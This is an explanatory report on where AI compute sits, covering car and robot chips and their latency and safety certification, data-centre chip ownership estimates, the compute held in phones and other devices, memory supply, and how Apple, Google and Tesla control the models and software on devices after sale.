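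An image signal processor then turns the raw readings into a usable picture. Each pixel has recorded only one colour, so the processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It also reduces noise and adjusts the brightness. On Thor, Orin's successor, it handles 3.5 billion pixels per second and takes a little over 2 milliseconds to process the frame.

Next, neural networks on the GPU find lanes, vehicles and people, and estimate how far away they are. The general-purpose processor compares the results with earlier frames and with data from other sensors such as radar, predicts where the vehicles and people are going, and chooses a path. Suppose the networks take 20 milliseconds and the planning takes 10.

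In a typical design, a separate safety microcontroller checks that the resulting command is plausible and rejects commands such as a sharp turn at high speed. NVIDIA (2025) lists such a chip, made by Renesas, in its Thor developer kit. The command then travels over the car's control network (CAN) to the steering motor. At a common CAN speed of 500 kilobits per second, a short message takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send.

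The total is about 50 milliseconds, during which the car travels 1.5 metres. A 100-millisecond network delay would triple both. New frames arrive every 33 milliseconds, so the computer works on more than one frame at a time.

Some newer systems replace much of this chain with a single large network that turns images into a planned path. Memory speed then matters more. Thor reads 273 gigabytes per second from memory, so reading a network's 4 billion 4-bit weights once would take at least 7 milliseconds.

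### Car chips compared

The table below uses NVIDIA's specifications for its own chips. For Tesla's current computer, AI4, Electrek estimated the speed and bandwidth, and EVwire estimated the power. SMM's *Horizon Robotics completes power-on of Journey 6B in-car smart computing solution* gives the range for the Chinese company Horizon's Journey 6 family. Horizon Robotics' *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives its sales. The Israeli company Mobileye (2026) gives the total for its EyeQ chips, and the speed for the EyeQ6 High is the one it announced in 2022. The Qualcomm chip is an industrial model described in Radxa's *紧凑型工业级边缘 AI 计算设备*, so it is only a rough guide to Qualcomm's car chips.

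| Chip | Peak speed (TOPS) | Memory | Power | Supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Thor | 1,000 (8-bit) | 64 GB, 273 GB per second | 350 W for the whole developer kit | – |
| Nvidia Orin | 254 (8-bit) | 32 GB, 200 GB per second | – | – |
| Tesla AI4 (two chips) | 100–150 (8-bit) | 384 GB per second | 160–200 W | Tesla's own cars |
| Mobileye EyeQ6 High | 34 | – | – | More than 250 million vehicles, all EyeQ generations |
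| Horizon Journey 6 family | 18–560 | – | – | 2.2 million Journey chips in the first half of 2026 |
| Qualcomm IQ-9075 (industrial) | 200 (sparse) | 36 GB | – | – |

Mobileye's chips are in by far the most vehicles of any supplier in the table, and they include some of the slowest. Most of those vehicles have basic driver assistance, such as emergency braking and lane keeping, which needs only a few TOPS. The fastest chips are for cars that steer themselves through city traffic while the driver supervises.

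Horizon sells to both markets. It reports a 50 percent share of driver-assistance systems among Chinese car brands, and a 22.8 percent share of the computers for city driving. An unnamed US company, presumably Nvidia, leads the city-driving market. Horizon says the two companies together have over 60 percent of that market, so the leader has more than 37 percent. Foreign carmakers also use Horizon's chips in China. Volkswagen's joint ventures there plan to put them in seven new electric models, and a Toyota joint venture began producing a model with them in the first half of 2026.

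Tesla's AI4 is an unusual design, with about a tenth to a seventh of Thor's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. It uses the kind of memory found in gaming graphics cards, which is fast but draws a lot of power. Electrek sees this as a sign that memory had been limiting Tesla's software. Reports about the next version, AI5, are consistent with that. Notebookcheck reports nine times as much memory, while TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip* (2026) reports five times the useful computing power of two AI4 chips. Musk's better-known figure of 40 times applies only "by some metrics", according to his remark quoted by Tom's Hardware.

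EVwire's estimates of AI5's power draw range from about 250 watts to 800 watts under heavy load. An electric car cruising at 110 km/h uses roughly 22 kilowatts, so 800 watts would add less than 4 percent. In slow city traffic, where the car might average 4 kilowatts, 800 watts would add 20 percent.

### What certification adds

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of a car's electronics. Under it, engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. The ratings combine into a level from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Losing control of the steering at speed would usually be rated ASIL D.

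For random hardware faults, the ASIL D target is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of operation. In a fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, a system that only just met the target would have four such failures a year.

A stray particle can flip a bit in an ordinary processor and cause an undetected error. Safety chips therefore duplicate circuits. In lock-step operation, two processor cores do the work of one, carrying out the same instructions while a comparator checks that their outputs match. If the outputs differ, the system switches to a safe state, such as handing control back to the driver. AMD's *助力构建真实世界系统* assumes lock-step on every core in its speed estimate for a new family of car and industrial chips. AMD describes protection at safety levels ASIL D for cars and SIL 3, the counterpart for industrial machines, that extends from the processor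 through the chip's internal connections to main memory.

Duplicating the much larger AI circuits would be expensive. Many designs instead add a safety island, a small independent processor that monitors the rest of the chip. The M57, a car chip from the Chinese company Axera (爱芯元智), has one. Axera's *芯生不凡 智启全球* (2025) claims both ASIL B and ASIL D for the chip, presumably with ASIL D, the stricter level, applying to the island. Tesla puts two separate AI4 chips in each computer.

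These measures detect hardware faults but not a neural network's errors. If every circuit works and the network mistakes a white lorry for the sky, lock-step cores will compute the same wrong answer. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a fault, and vehicle approval law covers the car as a whole.

Heat also constrains car chips, which commonly have to work in surroundings from −40°C to 105°C or more. Hot circuits leak more current, so Axera's power figure for the M57, at most 3.5 watts with the silicon at 125°C, is more informative than one given at room temperature. Nvidia's in-vehicle developer kit supports only 0 to 45°C. That range is enough for many test cars but not for production cars, whose boards Nvidia leaves to the car industry's suppliers.

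Carmakers may build a model for seven years and need spare parts for another ten, so they look for chips that will remain available for at least a decade. If they switch to a faster chip partway through, they have to repeat much of the testing and safety assessment.

All this slows hardware change. Axera announced the M57 in April 2025 and reported 17 months later, in September 2026, that the chip had reached production cars for the European Union (爱芯元智, 2026). Tesla finished AI5's design in April 2026, but Notebookcheck expects volume production only in 2027 and AI6 no earlier than 2028. Horizon expects to finish designing its next chip, Journey 7, in the second quarter of 2027. Nvidia dates its car computers to 2016, 2018, 2021 and 2024, two to three years apart, whereas AMD replaced its leading data-centre chip after about a year. Certification is only part of the reason, because designing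 and testing the rest of a car also takes years.

### Robots

Robots use many of the same chips. Nvidia's Jetson T5000, the robot computer described earlier, is closely related to Thor and has 128 gigabytes of memory. TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available* gives its launch price as $2,999. Nvidia also describes a version for factories and medical equipment that adds a safety island. Similar commercial modules are also found in military drones. In China, Horizon says its associate D-Robotics supplies more than half of the companies that make AI-controlled robots.

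A robot usually needs at least two computers because its tasks run at different speeds. Motor controllers often correct a joint's position 1,000 times a second. A chip that reads memory at 273 gigabytes per second can run a model with 4 billion 4-bit weights at most about 136 times a second, and real speeds are lower. The large model therefore sets the hand's next movement, while a microcontroller keeps the hand steady between updates. The microcontroller can still stop the arm if the large model stalls.

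### Factory cameras and small sensors

Chips designed for particular tasks remain the most common type of industrial AI chip, which ABI Research attributes to their energy efficiency and lower running costs. Its *Edge AI Inference & Training Chipset Shipment by Architecture* (2026) forecasts that shipments of edge AI chips, excluding those for personal and work devices, will grow 17 percent a year to about 1.6 billion in 2031. That implies roughly 730 million in 2026.

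If parts move along a factory belt at 2 metres per second and the gate that removes faulty ones is half a metre past the camera, the system has 250 milliseconds to photograph a part, check it for faults and move the gate. A small chip is fast enough for this. Axera's older AX620A camera chip performs 3.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second on about a watt, according to CNX Software's *AXERA AX620A 4K AI SoC delivers up to 14.4 TOPS*.

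Newer camera chips can also run small language models. In 2026, Amlogic, another Chinese chip maker, announced two chips with 8-TOPS NPUs, one for battery-powered cameras and the other for machine vision and robots. According to RFID世界网's *端侧AI算力下沉提速！晶晨6nm边缘AI SoC双芯齐发* (2026), production was expected in the fourth quarter.

At the fast end, the Metis chip from the start-up Axelera does digital arithmetic inside its memory, which lets it reach 210 TOPS while typically drawing less than 10 watts. Its modules cost less than $600, according to Moyer in *Axelera Offers 210 TOPS For The Edge*. At the other extreme, microcontrollers monitor a motor's vibration for signs of a worn bearing. They may run for years on a battery and send a message only when something changes.

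### Large models on site

Axera launched the AX8860 in October 2026 to run large models in factories, warehouses and robots. The launch announcement, carried by 电子产品世界 as *智造无界，算力抵达｜爱芯元智工博会发布 AX8860，构筑物理 AI 边端大算力底座* (2026), lists 256 TOPS, 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second. 中华网's *AXERA 中国工博会看点回顾* (2026) gives 128 gigabytes as the maximum. The chip can also decode 64 video streams at once, so a single chip could serve a whole production hall.

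Axera describes the AX8860's 256 TOPS as "mixed-precision" and mentions support for 4-bit numbers, but does not say which precision the figure refers to. The AX620A is four times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. If 256 is a 4-bit figure and the same ratio applies, the AX8860 would reach 64 TOPS at 8 bits. The announcement also gives no power figure. RFID世界网 says chips of this kind have to stay within tens of watts, but this describes the market and is not a measurement of the AX8860.

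Memory is the more unusual feature. GPT-OSS-120B, the 60-gigabyte model that did best in the Stanford-led study of local AI, would fit with plenty of room for its key-value cache. It uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each word-piece, so it could produce at most about 110 word-pieces per second. A 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters each time would be limited to eight per second.

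Thor and the Jetson T5000 also have 273 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. So does Horizon's newest car chip, the 650-TOPS Starry 6P, according to SMM's *Horizon Robotics Launched Its First Cabin-Driving Integrated Whole-Vehicle Intelligent Agent Chip* (2026). Nvidia's chips reach this bandwidth with 256 data lines that each carry about 8.5 gigabits per second, and the others probably do the same. All four chips therefore have the same maximum speed when generating text for a single user, with any model that fits in their memory.

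Actual speeds may be far below the limit. CNX Software's *M5Stack LLM-8850 card* (2025) describes a $99 card with an earlier Axera chip, 8 gigabytes of memory and a maximum power of 7 watts. The card produced 12.88 word-pieces per second with a 0.6-billion-weight model, although its memory should allow about 57 at 8 bits per weight. If the AX8860 fell short of its limit by the same proportion, it would run the 70-billion-weight model at fewer than two word-pieces per second, which is too slow for conversation but might be enough to write an inspection report overnight.

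At the launch, a partner company demonstrated robots that used a model running on Axera's hardware to inspect connectors, insert parts and cut material. Axera published no success rates.

### How fleets and data centres work together

Cars and robots run finished models, but improving those models still takes a data centre. The carmaker sends its vehicles software that detects particular events, such as hard braking or a disagreement between two sensors. When one occurs, the car saves a short clip and later uploads it. At the data centre, the clips are labelled and used to train a new version of the model. Before release, the new version can run in "shadow mode" on customers' cars, where it makes predictions without controlling the car. Engineers study its mistakes, collect more clips of similar situations and train the model again. When they are satisfied, they send an update to the fleet.

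Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described one such project at a computer-vision conference in June 2021. Tesla wanted to stop using radar and have its cars judge distance and speed from cameras alone. Its engineers wrote 221 triggers for collecting clips and went through seven rounds of shadow mode. They collected a million ten-second clips from eight cameras, with 6 billion labelled objects and a total size of 1.5 petabytes. Tesla trained its networks on a cluster with 5,760 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

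By those figures, each clip averages 1.5 gigabytes and takes ten minutes to upload at 20 megabits per second. An hour of driving recorded the same way would take 60 hours to upload, so the car has to select what it sends. The project is five years old, and newer driving models presumably need more data, but home internet connections still limit how much each car can send.

Some carmakers buy chips for both their cars and their data centres. Tesla has designed its own chips for cars since about 2016 and for data centres since about 2018, according to SemiAnalysis, although its 2021 training cluster used Nvidia chips.

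Mobileye runs a different kind of data loop, collecting information about roads from customers' cars. In 2026 it won a contract from the carmaker Stellantis for "Cloud-Enhanced" driver assistance. Executives told investors that this was mainly a software upgrade to an existing programme, according to StatementDog's *Mobileye Global Inc (MBLY) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). A system with more cameras would have needed new design and testing.

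Updates let a car improve without new hardware, but each new AI model still has to run on the chip the car was built with. If a company lost its data-centre capacity, its cars would still drive with the models they had, but it would struggle to train better ones. The maker can also change a car through updates, which is a separate question of control.

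## Who owns AI compute and who makes the chips

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's data-centre AI compute at the end of 2025. Its data on chip sales, owners and users are the best-known public count of this hardware. They leave out phones, laptops, gaming GPUs and car chips, so the compute in devices needs a separate estimate.

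### The data-centre total

An H100's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of these TPUs as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of that total, mostly to companies other than Google. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives sales by designer for the last quarter of 2025.

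| Designer | H100-equivalents sold, last quarter of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold rate continued, chip makers sold another 22 million H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the total to about 42 million. Li's finding that total computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year points to about 40 million. *Broadcom TPU compute shipments doubled from Q2 to Q3 2026* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that about 800,000 of Google's TPUs shipped in the third quarter, with 2 million H100-equivalents of compute. That is twice the figure for the last quarter of 2025, which fits the 2.5-fold annual rate.

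The trade press article *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 large sites have about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of all deployed AI compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. This is weaker confirmation because some of those sites were still under construction.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Most chip companies do not publish unit sales. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's by splitting its quarterly AI computing revenue between chip models, based on the company's comments to investors, and dividing each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For example, if H100s brought in $20 billion in a quarter at $25,000 each, Nvidia sold 800,000 of them.

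Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell error matters more because each of those chips counts as about 2.5 H100s. With both errors included, the model's total is nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents too low, a modest gap compared with Nvidia's 13 million.

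The evidence for other companies varies. Epoch AI estimates Google's stock of TPUs from the estimated cost of making each chip and the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Its 90 percent range is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Amazon has disclosed how many of its main chips it has deployed. The Huawei figures rely on outside analysts.

Working out who bought the chips is harder. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates and adjusts the result for each company's capital spending. It also counts a chip when the maker delivers it, often to a company that assembles servers, so the chip may not be in use for months.

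### Owners, users and countries

An article reposted on longform.social gives Epoch AI's figures for three of the five largest owners. Subtracting the four known holdings from the five owners' combined 71 percent share leaves about 3.4 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | about 3.4 million (by subtraction) | 17% |
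| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | under 5 million | 24% |

The five companies' combined share was 63 percent at the start of 2024. All except Meta rent out computing to other companies, including most of the developers they compete with. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90 percent range: 1.25 million to 2.19 million) and Anthropic used more than 1 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says both own very little of this hardware, although Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

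OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the most advanced models. Google and Meta, for example, use much of theirs to choose which advertisements and posts to show.

The United States received 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. This estimate uses customs records and includes chips made in China. China's 10 percent is about twice its share in the table, partly because it is based on where chips ended up, while the table shows what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

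The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Even if all were H100s, 100,000 such chips would add only half a percentage point to China's share.

### The compute in devices

A billion phones with chips rated at 35 TOPS would nominally equal about 18 million H100s (35 ÷ 1,979 × 1 billion). Phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year, but most have slower chips, so reaching this total would take several years' sales of expensive models. The table adds other devices, using round numbers that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

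| Devices | Assumed number | Assumed 8-bit speed of each (TOPS) | Nominal H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1 billion | 35 | 17.7 million |
| Gaming GPUs | 100 million | 120 | 6.1 million |
| Laptops with an NPU | 100 million | 45 | 2.3 million |
| Cars that can steer themselves in some conditions | 10 million | 200 | 1.0 million |
| Cars with basic driver assistance | 250 million | 3 | 0.4 million |

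The total is about 27 million, roughly two-thirds of the 40 million or so in data centres and more than the data-centre total at the end of 2025.

Little of this capacity is usable. Suppose every owner used a 4-billion-weight model on their phone to write text for ten minutes a day. At a maximum of 38 word-pieces per second, each phone would do about 0.3 trillion operations per second. That is under 1 percent of its rating, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Averaged over the day, the billion phones would do as much arithmetic as 1,100 H100s running at their rated speed. H100s don't reach that speed in practice either, so the same work might take several thousand of them.

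Phones could do much more if they worked while charging. Eight hours of charging a night would give them a third of the day to work, and a hot phone may slow to a quarter of its initial speed, as in the earlier video example. Together, these limits reduce 18 million H100-equivalents to about 1.5 million, roughly the capacity of Colossus 2 alone. The total would be lower still if the work did not keep the NPU fully busy.

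A billion phones with 8 gigabytes of memory each have 8 billion gigabytes in total, over five times as much as 18 million H100s. But no phone can hold a 70-billion-weight model, and home internet connections are too slow for phones to share one efficiently. The phones also belong to a billion people. Google can assign 100,000 of its chips to one customer, but anyone who wanted the same compute from phones would need permission from millions of owners.

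Gaming GPUs are probably the most useful part of the device total. The best ones can run models with around 40 billion weights, and they have fans and mains power. Leaving them out of the count therefore matters more than leaving out cars.

### Two markets for chips

Phone makers sell about 1.2 billion phones a year, while Nvidia took three years to sell the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Huang counted. But Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing rose from $11.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Qualcomm, one of the two largest suppliers of Android phone processors, had revenue of about $44 billion in both its 2022 and 2025 financial years, with a fall to about $36 billion in between.

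Several things held back sales of device chips after 2022. Many people had bought phones and laptops during the pandemic and kept them for longer, which left shops and manufacturers with unsold stock. Carmakers and factories had stockpiled chips during the 2021 shortage and later cut their orders while they used them up. The new chatbots ran in data centres, so most of the spending on them went there. An NPU is one block on a chip that the phone maker would have bought anyway, so a faster NPU does not necessarily earn the chipmaker much more money.

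Computing power also costs more on data-centre chips than on phone chips. An H100 at $25,000 costs about $13 per trillion operations per second, compared with about $3 for a phone processor at an assumed price of $100. The H100's price also covers faster memory and links, and Nvidia's gross margin of around 75 percent. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, while Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

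### Shared factories and designs

Data-centre chips and phone processors come from many of the same factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, as well as Apple's processors and the fastest ones for Android phones, so an interruption there would affect both phones and data centres. Samsung makes some of its own phone processors and Tesla's AI4 car computer. Phones and data centres also both use designs from Arm, a British company that licenses processor cores to other chip makers. Nearly every phone has Arm cores, as does the processor that Nvidia pairs with every two GPUs in its GB200 systems.

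When factory space is short, data-centre customers can afford to pay more. A standard 300-millimetre silicon wafer has room for about 63 chips the size of an H100, or 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres. At the prices above, and ignoring faulty chips, one wafer holds $1.6 million of H100s or $64,000 of phone processors.

Epoch AI found that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than of these wafers, limited AI chip production in 2025. Advanced packaging joins a GPU to its memory on a shared base. Phones rarely need such packaging, but they use memory from the same companies.

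### Competition for memory

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, including the high-bandwidth memory in data-centre accelerators and the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. A factory can switch some production between the two. Micron has said that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, partly because the stacked chips need room for vertical connections.

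In the third quarter of 2026, 800,000 of Google's TPUs shipped. If each had 192 gigabytes of memory, like the seventh-generation model, together they used about 154 million gigabytes. This memory takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the same factories could instead have made 460 million gigabytes of the ordinary kind, enough for 38 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. Google accounted for only about a fifth of the AI compute sold in late 2025.

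The shortage has raised prices. Samsung's contract price for a 32-gigabyte computer memory module rose from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November. TrendForce, a research firm that tracks memory prices, then forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise by at least another 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. That increase would take the module to about $450, adding $300 to the cost of a laptop in six months. Phone makers buy a different type of memory, often under longer contracts, so their costs don't follow these prices exactly.

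Higher memory prices inflated the value of China's chip exports, which rose 96 percent in the first half of 2026, according to James (2026) in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*.

A device maker can pass on the cost, accept a lower profit or fit less memory. Fitting less memory limits local AI. For example, a phone with 8 gigabytes instead of 12 could barely run the 9-billion-weight models in Artificial Analysis's tests. Demand from data centres can therefore reduce the size of the models people run at home, even though it also pays for better memory technology in the long run.

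### Chips from older factories

Many device chips don't need the newest factories. Chip makers name their manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes that have denser transistors. The STM32N6 microcontroller uses a 16-nanometre process and Axelera's Metis a 12-nanometre one, while the fastest phone processors now use 3 nanometres or less. Older processes are much cheaper to design for, and a device such as a factory sensor already uses very little power.

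More companies can make these chips. GlobalFoundries has factories in the United States, Germany and Singapore, UMC is based in Taiwan, and SMIC is China's largest contract manufacturer. James reports that the average chip China exports is worth about a dollar, so $177 billion of exports in six months is roughly 177 billion chips. Most of them have nothing to do with AI, but the number gives an idea of China's capacity to make simple chips.

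China is much weaker in data-centre chips. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because US export controls restrict its manufacturing. Horizon's large share of the Chinese driver-assistance market reflects success in design more than in manufacturing, since the company has relied on TSMC to make its chips.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. It separates the positions a country holds through companies based there from those it holds through work done on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but production there accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips for foreign firms.

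A government can set rules for a factory on its soil but may have no say over the designs of the chips made there. If a domestic company manufactures abroad, the government may have a say over the designs but not the factory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither hosting the factory nor being the company's home country gives a government control by itself. They also find that national AI policies tend to mention language models and investment but overlook materials, packaging and networking equipment. That looks like a serious omission, since packaging and memory held back AI chips in 2025.

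### Access in poorer countries

Countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18 percent of AI compute. AI that runs on devices could help people in places with few data centres and poor networks. More than 2 billion people do not use the internet, and many others have slow or unreliable connections. Small image models already work well in these conditions. For example, PlantVillage Nuru, an app for farmers, recognises cassava diseases from a phone photograph without an internet connection.

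Language models are harder to provide this way because people with the worst connections often have the cheapest phones. On a phone with 4 gigabytes of memory, even a model with 2.6 billion weights would leave little memory for the operating system.

Running an AI model locally doesn't necessarily save data. Downloading a 2-gigabyte model takes about four and a half hours at 1 megabit per second. If a written answer from a data centre uses 50 kilobytes, including everything else the app sends, 2 gigabytes would cover 40,000 answers, or ten a day for 11 years. For text, local AI is therefore most useful to people who have no reliable connection, can't afford a cloud service or don't want to send it their questions. Images, speech and video use far more data, so the case for processing them locally is stronger.

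A less hopeful view is that people who rely on models running on their own devices will get weaker ones, while a few companies own the strongest. Phone-sized models already trail the leading cloud models, most of all on long agent tasks, and data-centre ownership is becoming more concentrated. According to Synergy Research Group figures quoted by longform.social, the share of data-centre capacity in companies' own server rooms fell from 56 percent in 2018 to 32 percent now, while the largest cloud and internet companies have 48 percent and may have 67 percent by 2031. These figures include computing unrelated to AI.

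Both views are plausible, for different tasks. A small model is nearly as useful as a large one to a farmer identifying a plant disease, but far less useful to a programmer or researcher who needs an agent to work for several hours. A third possibility is for people to share a server. In Epoch AI's price listings, an H100 server costs about $35,000 per GPU, or roughly $280,000 for one with eight GPUs. That server could hold the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, with limited room for long conversations. A university or hospital group could afford one and serve people over a local network, but it would also need reliable electricity, skilled staff and developers who keep releasing their weights.

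## Who controls a device after it is sold

When AI runs on a device instead of in a data centre, photographs and messages can stay on the device. On most phones and cars, however, the company that supplies the system still decides what software the chip will run. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that local inference gives users "direct control over both the model and the data", which is mostly right about the data but wrong about the model on those devices. Their own review of 71 papers also suggests that owners lack control over the model, because about half the defences it covers protect a developer's model from theft, including theft by the device's owner.

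### The layers of a locked phone

When an iPhone starts, it first runs a small program called the Boot ROM, which Apple builds into the chip during manufacture. The program contains a public key, a number that can check Apple's digital signatures but not create them. Only Apple has the matching private key, which creates the signatures. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that the Boot ROM checks the signature on the next program, iBoot, before running it, and that iBoot then checks the core of the operating system. If someone has altered iBoot, the signature no longer matches, so the phone stops starting up and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore Apple's software.

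Apple can't change the Boot ROM after manufacture either. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the version used in every iPhone from the 4S to the X. No update could repair it, so owners of those phones gained a permanent way to run software that Apple had not signed.

Apple also controls which system versions an owner can install. During an update, the phone sends Apple's server its chip number, a random number and a fingerprint of each part of the new software (a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file does). According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, the server compares the fingerprints with those of permitted versions and signs an approval that works only on that phone. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. Once Apple stops approving a version, nobody can install it, even on a phone that used to run it. Owners can postpone an update,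 but they often can't undo it.

The next layer is the driver, the software through which programs use a piece of hardware. iPhone apps cannot operate the NPU directly. They give a model to Apple's software, which decides whether to run it on the NPU, the GPU or the main processor. On Android phones, the chip maker usually writes the driver and the phone maker installs it, so an app may be able to use the NPU on one phone but not another.

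All executable code on an iPhone also needs a certificate from Apple, which first verifies the developer's identity, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* states that outside the EU every app must come from the App Store and pass automated and human review. A competition law has since opened iPhones in Japan to other stores too.

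Companies can give employees in-house apps without using the store, but Apple must confirm each app the first time it runs. In January 2019 Apple revoked Facebook's certificate for in-house apps because Facebook had used it to give the public an app that collected their data. Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped working until Apple restored the certificate about a day later.

These checks apply to code, and a model's weights are data, so once Apple has approved an app that runs models, the app can load weights Apple has never examined. The owner of a locked phone can therefore run an open-weight model, but only while Apple accepts such apps.

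### Apple's built-in model

Apple supplies a language model with its operating system and lets other companies' apps use it. Developers can send it text and images, ask for answers in a fixed format, and let it call functions in their app. Apple's *Foundation Models* also describes how to run open-source models through the same software, and Apple lists cloud models such as Claude and Gemini as further options.

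Developers have less freedom to alter the built-in model. They can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model to a task, but Apple (2025) allows this only for purposes its acceptable-use rules permit. A clause of Apple's developer agreement, reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, also requires developers to maintain safeguards and keep their adapters compatible with the current model.

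Apple replaces the model when the user updates the phone's system, so an app can start behaving differently even though its developer has changed nothing. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists new versions with iOS 26.4 and iOS 27 and advises developers to test their prompts again. Developers can't keep the old model, which is available alongside the new one only during beta testing, so Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* tells them to record its answers in advance.

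For harder requests, an app can use a larger model on Apple's servers. The phone's model can take in about 4,000 word-pieces at a time and does not reason at length before answering. The server model can take in 32,000 and has three levels of reasoning. Developers can switch between them by changing one line of code, according to Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute*. Apple must first approve the developer, and each user has a daily limit, which a paid subscription can raise. Access is free for developers who belong to Apple's small-business programme and whose app has had fewer than 2 million first-time downloads.

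In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody except the user, not even Apple, can access personal data sent to its cloud AI servers. This protects the data but gives the user no say over the model. Under its usage terms, Apple may "change, suspend, remove, or disable" any of its AI features at any time without notice.

### Gemini Nano on Android

Google runs Gemini Nano inside AICore, a part of Android that several apps can share. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore downloads and updates the model and applies safety filters to requests and answers. It keeps no record of either. It doesn't connect to the internet directly, but downloads through a separate program whose code Google publishes, so outsiders can inspect it.

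Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists several limits on outside developers. An app can use the model only while the app is open on the screen. Each app also has a quota, and if it exceeds this, AICore refuses further requests for a time. The model runs on selected phones from 13 brands, and what it can do depends on the phone. On Samsung's Galaxy S25, apps can use it only for set tasks such as summaries, while on the newer S26 they can also write their own prompts.

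As with Apple's model, the app's developer decides when a request can go to a server. Google offers software that automatically switches to a larger cloud model if Gemini Nano is unavailable. An owner can ensure that a request stays on the phone by turning off the phone's internet connection.

Some Android makers let owners unlock the bootloader, the start-up program that checks signatures, and install a different operating system. But unlocking it disables Google's Gemini Nano model, according to Google documentation cited by Beebom Gadgets. Other models can still run, because Android developers can include their own in an app using LiteRT-LM, a tool described in a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer.

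### Cars with remote updates

A carmaker can have more control than a phone maker. Tesla signs each version of its software, and the car downloads it, checks the signature and installs it while parked. Owners can postpone an update, but they can't install another company's driving model. With the owner's permission, outside developers' apps can lock the doors or start charging, but they send their commands through Tesla's systems and don't run on the driving computer. The driving model runs on the car's computer, while the dashboard chatbot, Grok, runs in a data centre.

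Remote updates can change what an owner's hardware does. In September 2017, Tesla temporarily extended the range of some cars in Florida so their owners could escape Hurricane Irma. The cars' batteries already had the extra capacity, but Tesla had been limiting it in software.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. It sent the fix as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Four months later the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because crashes had continued.

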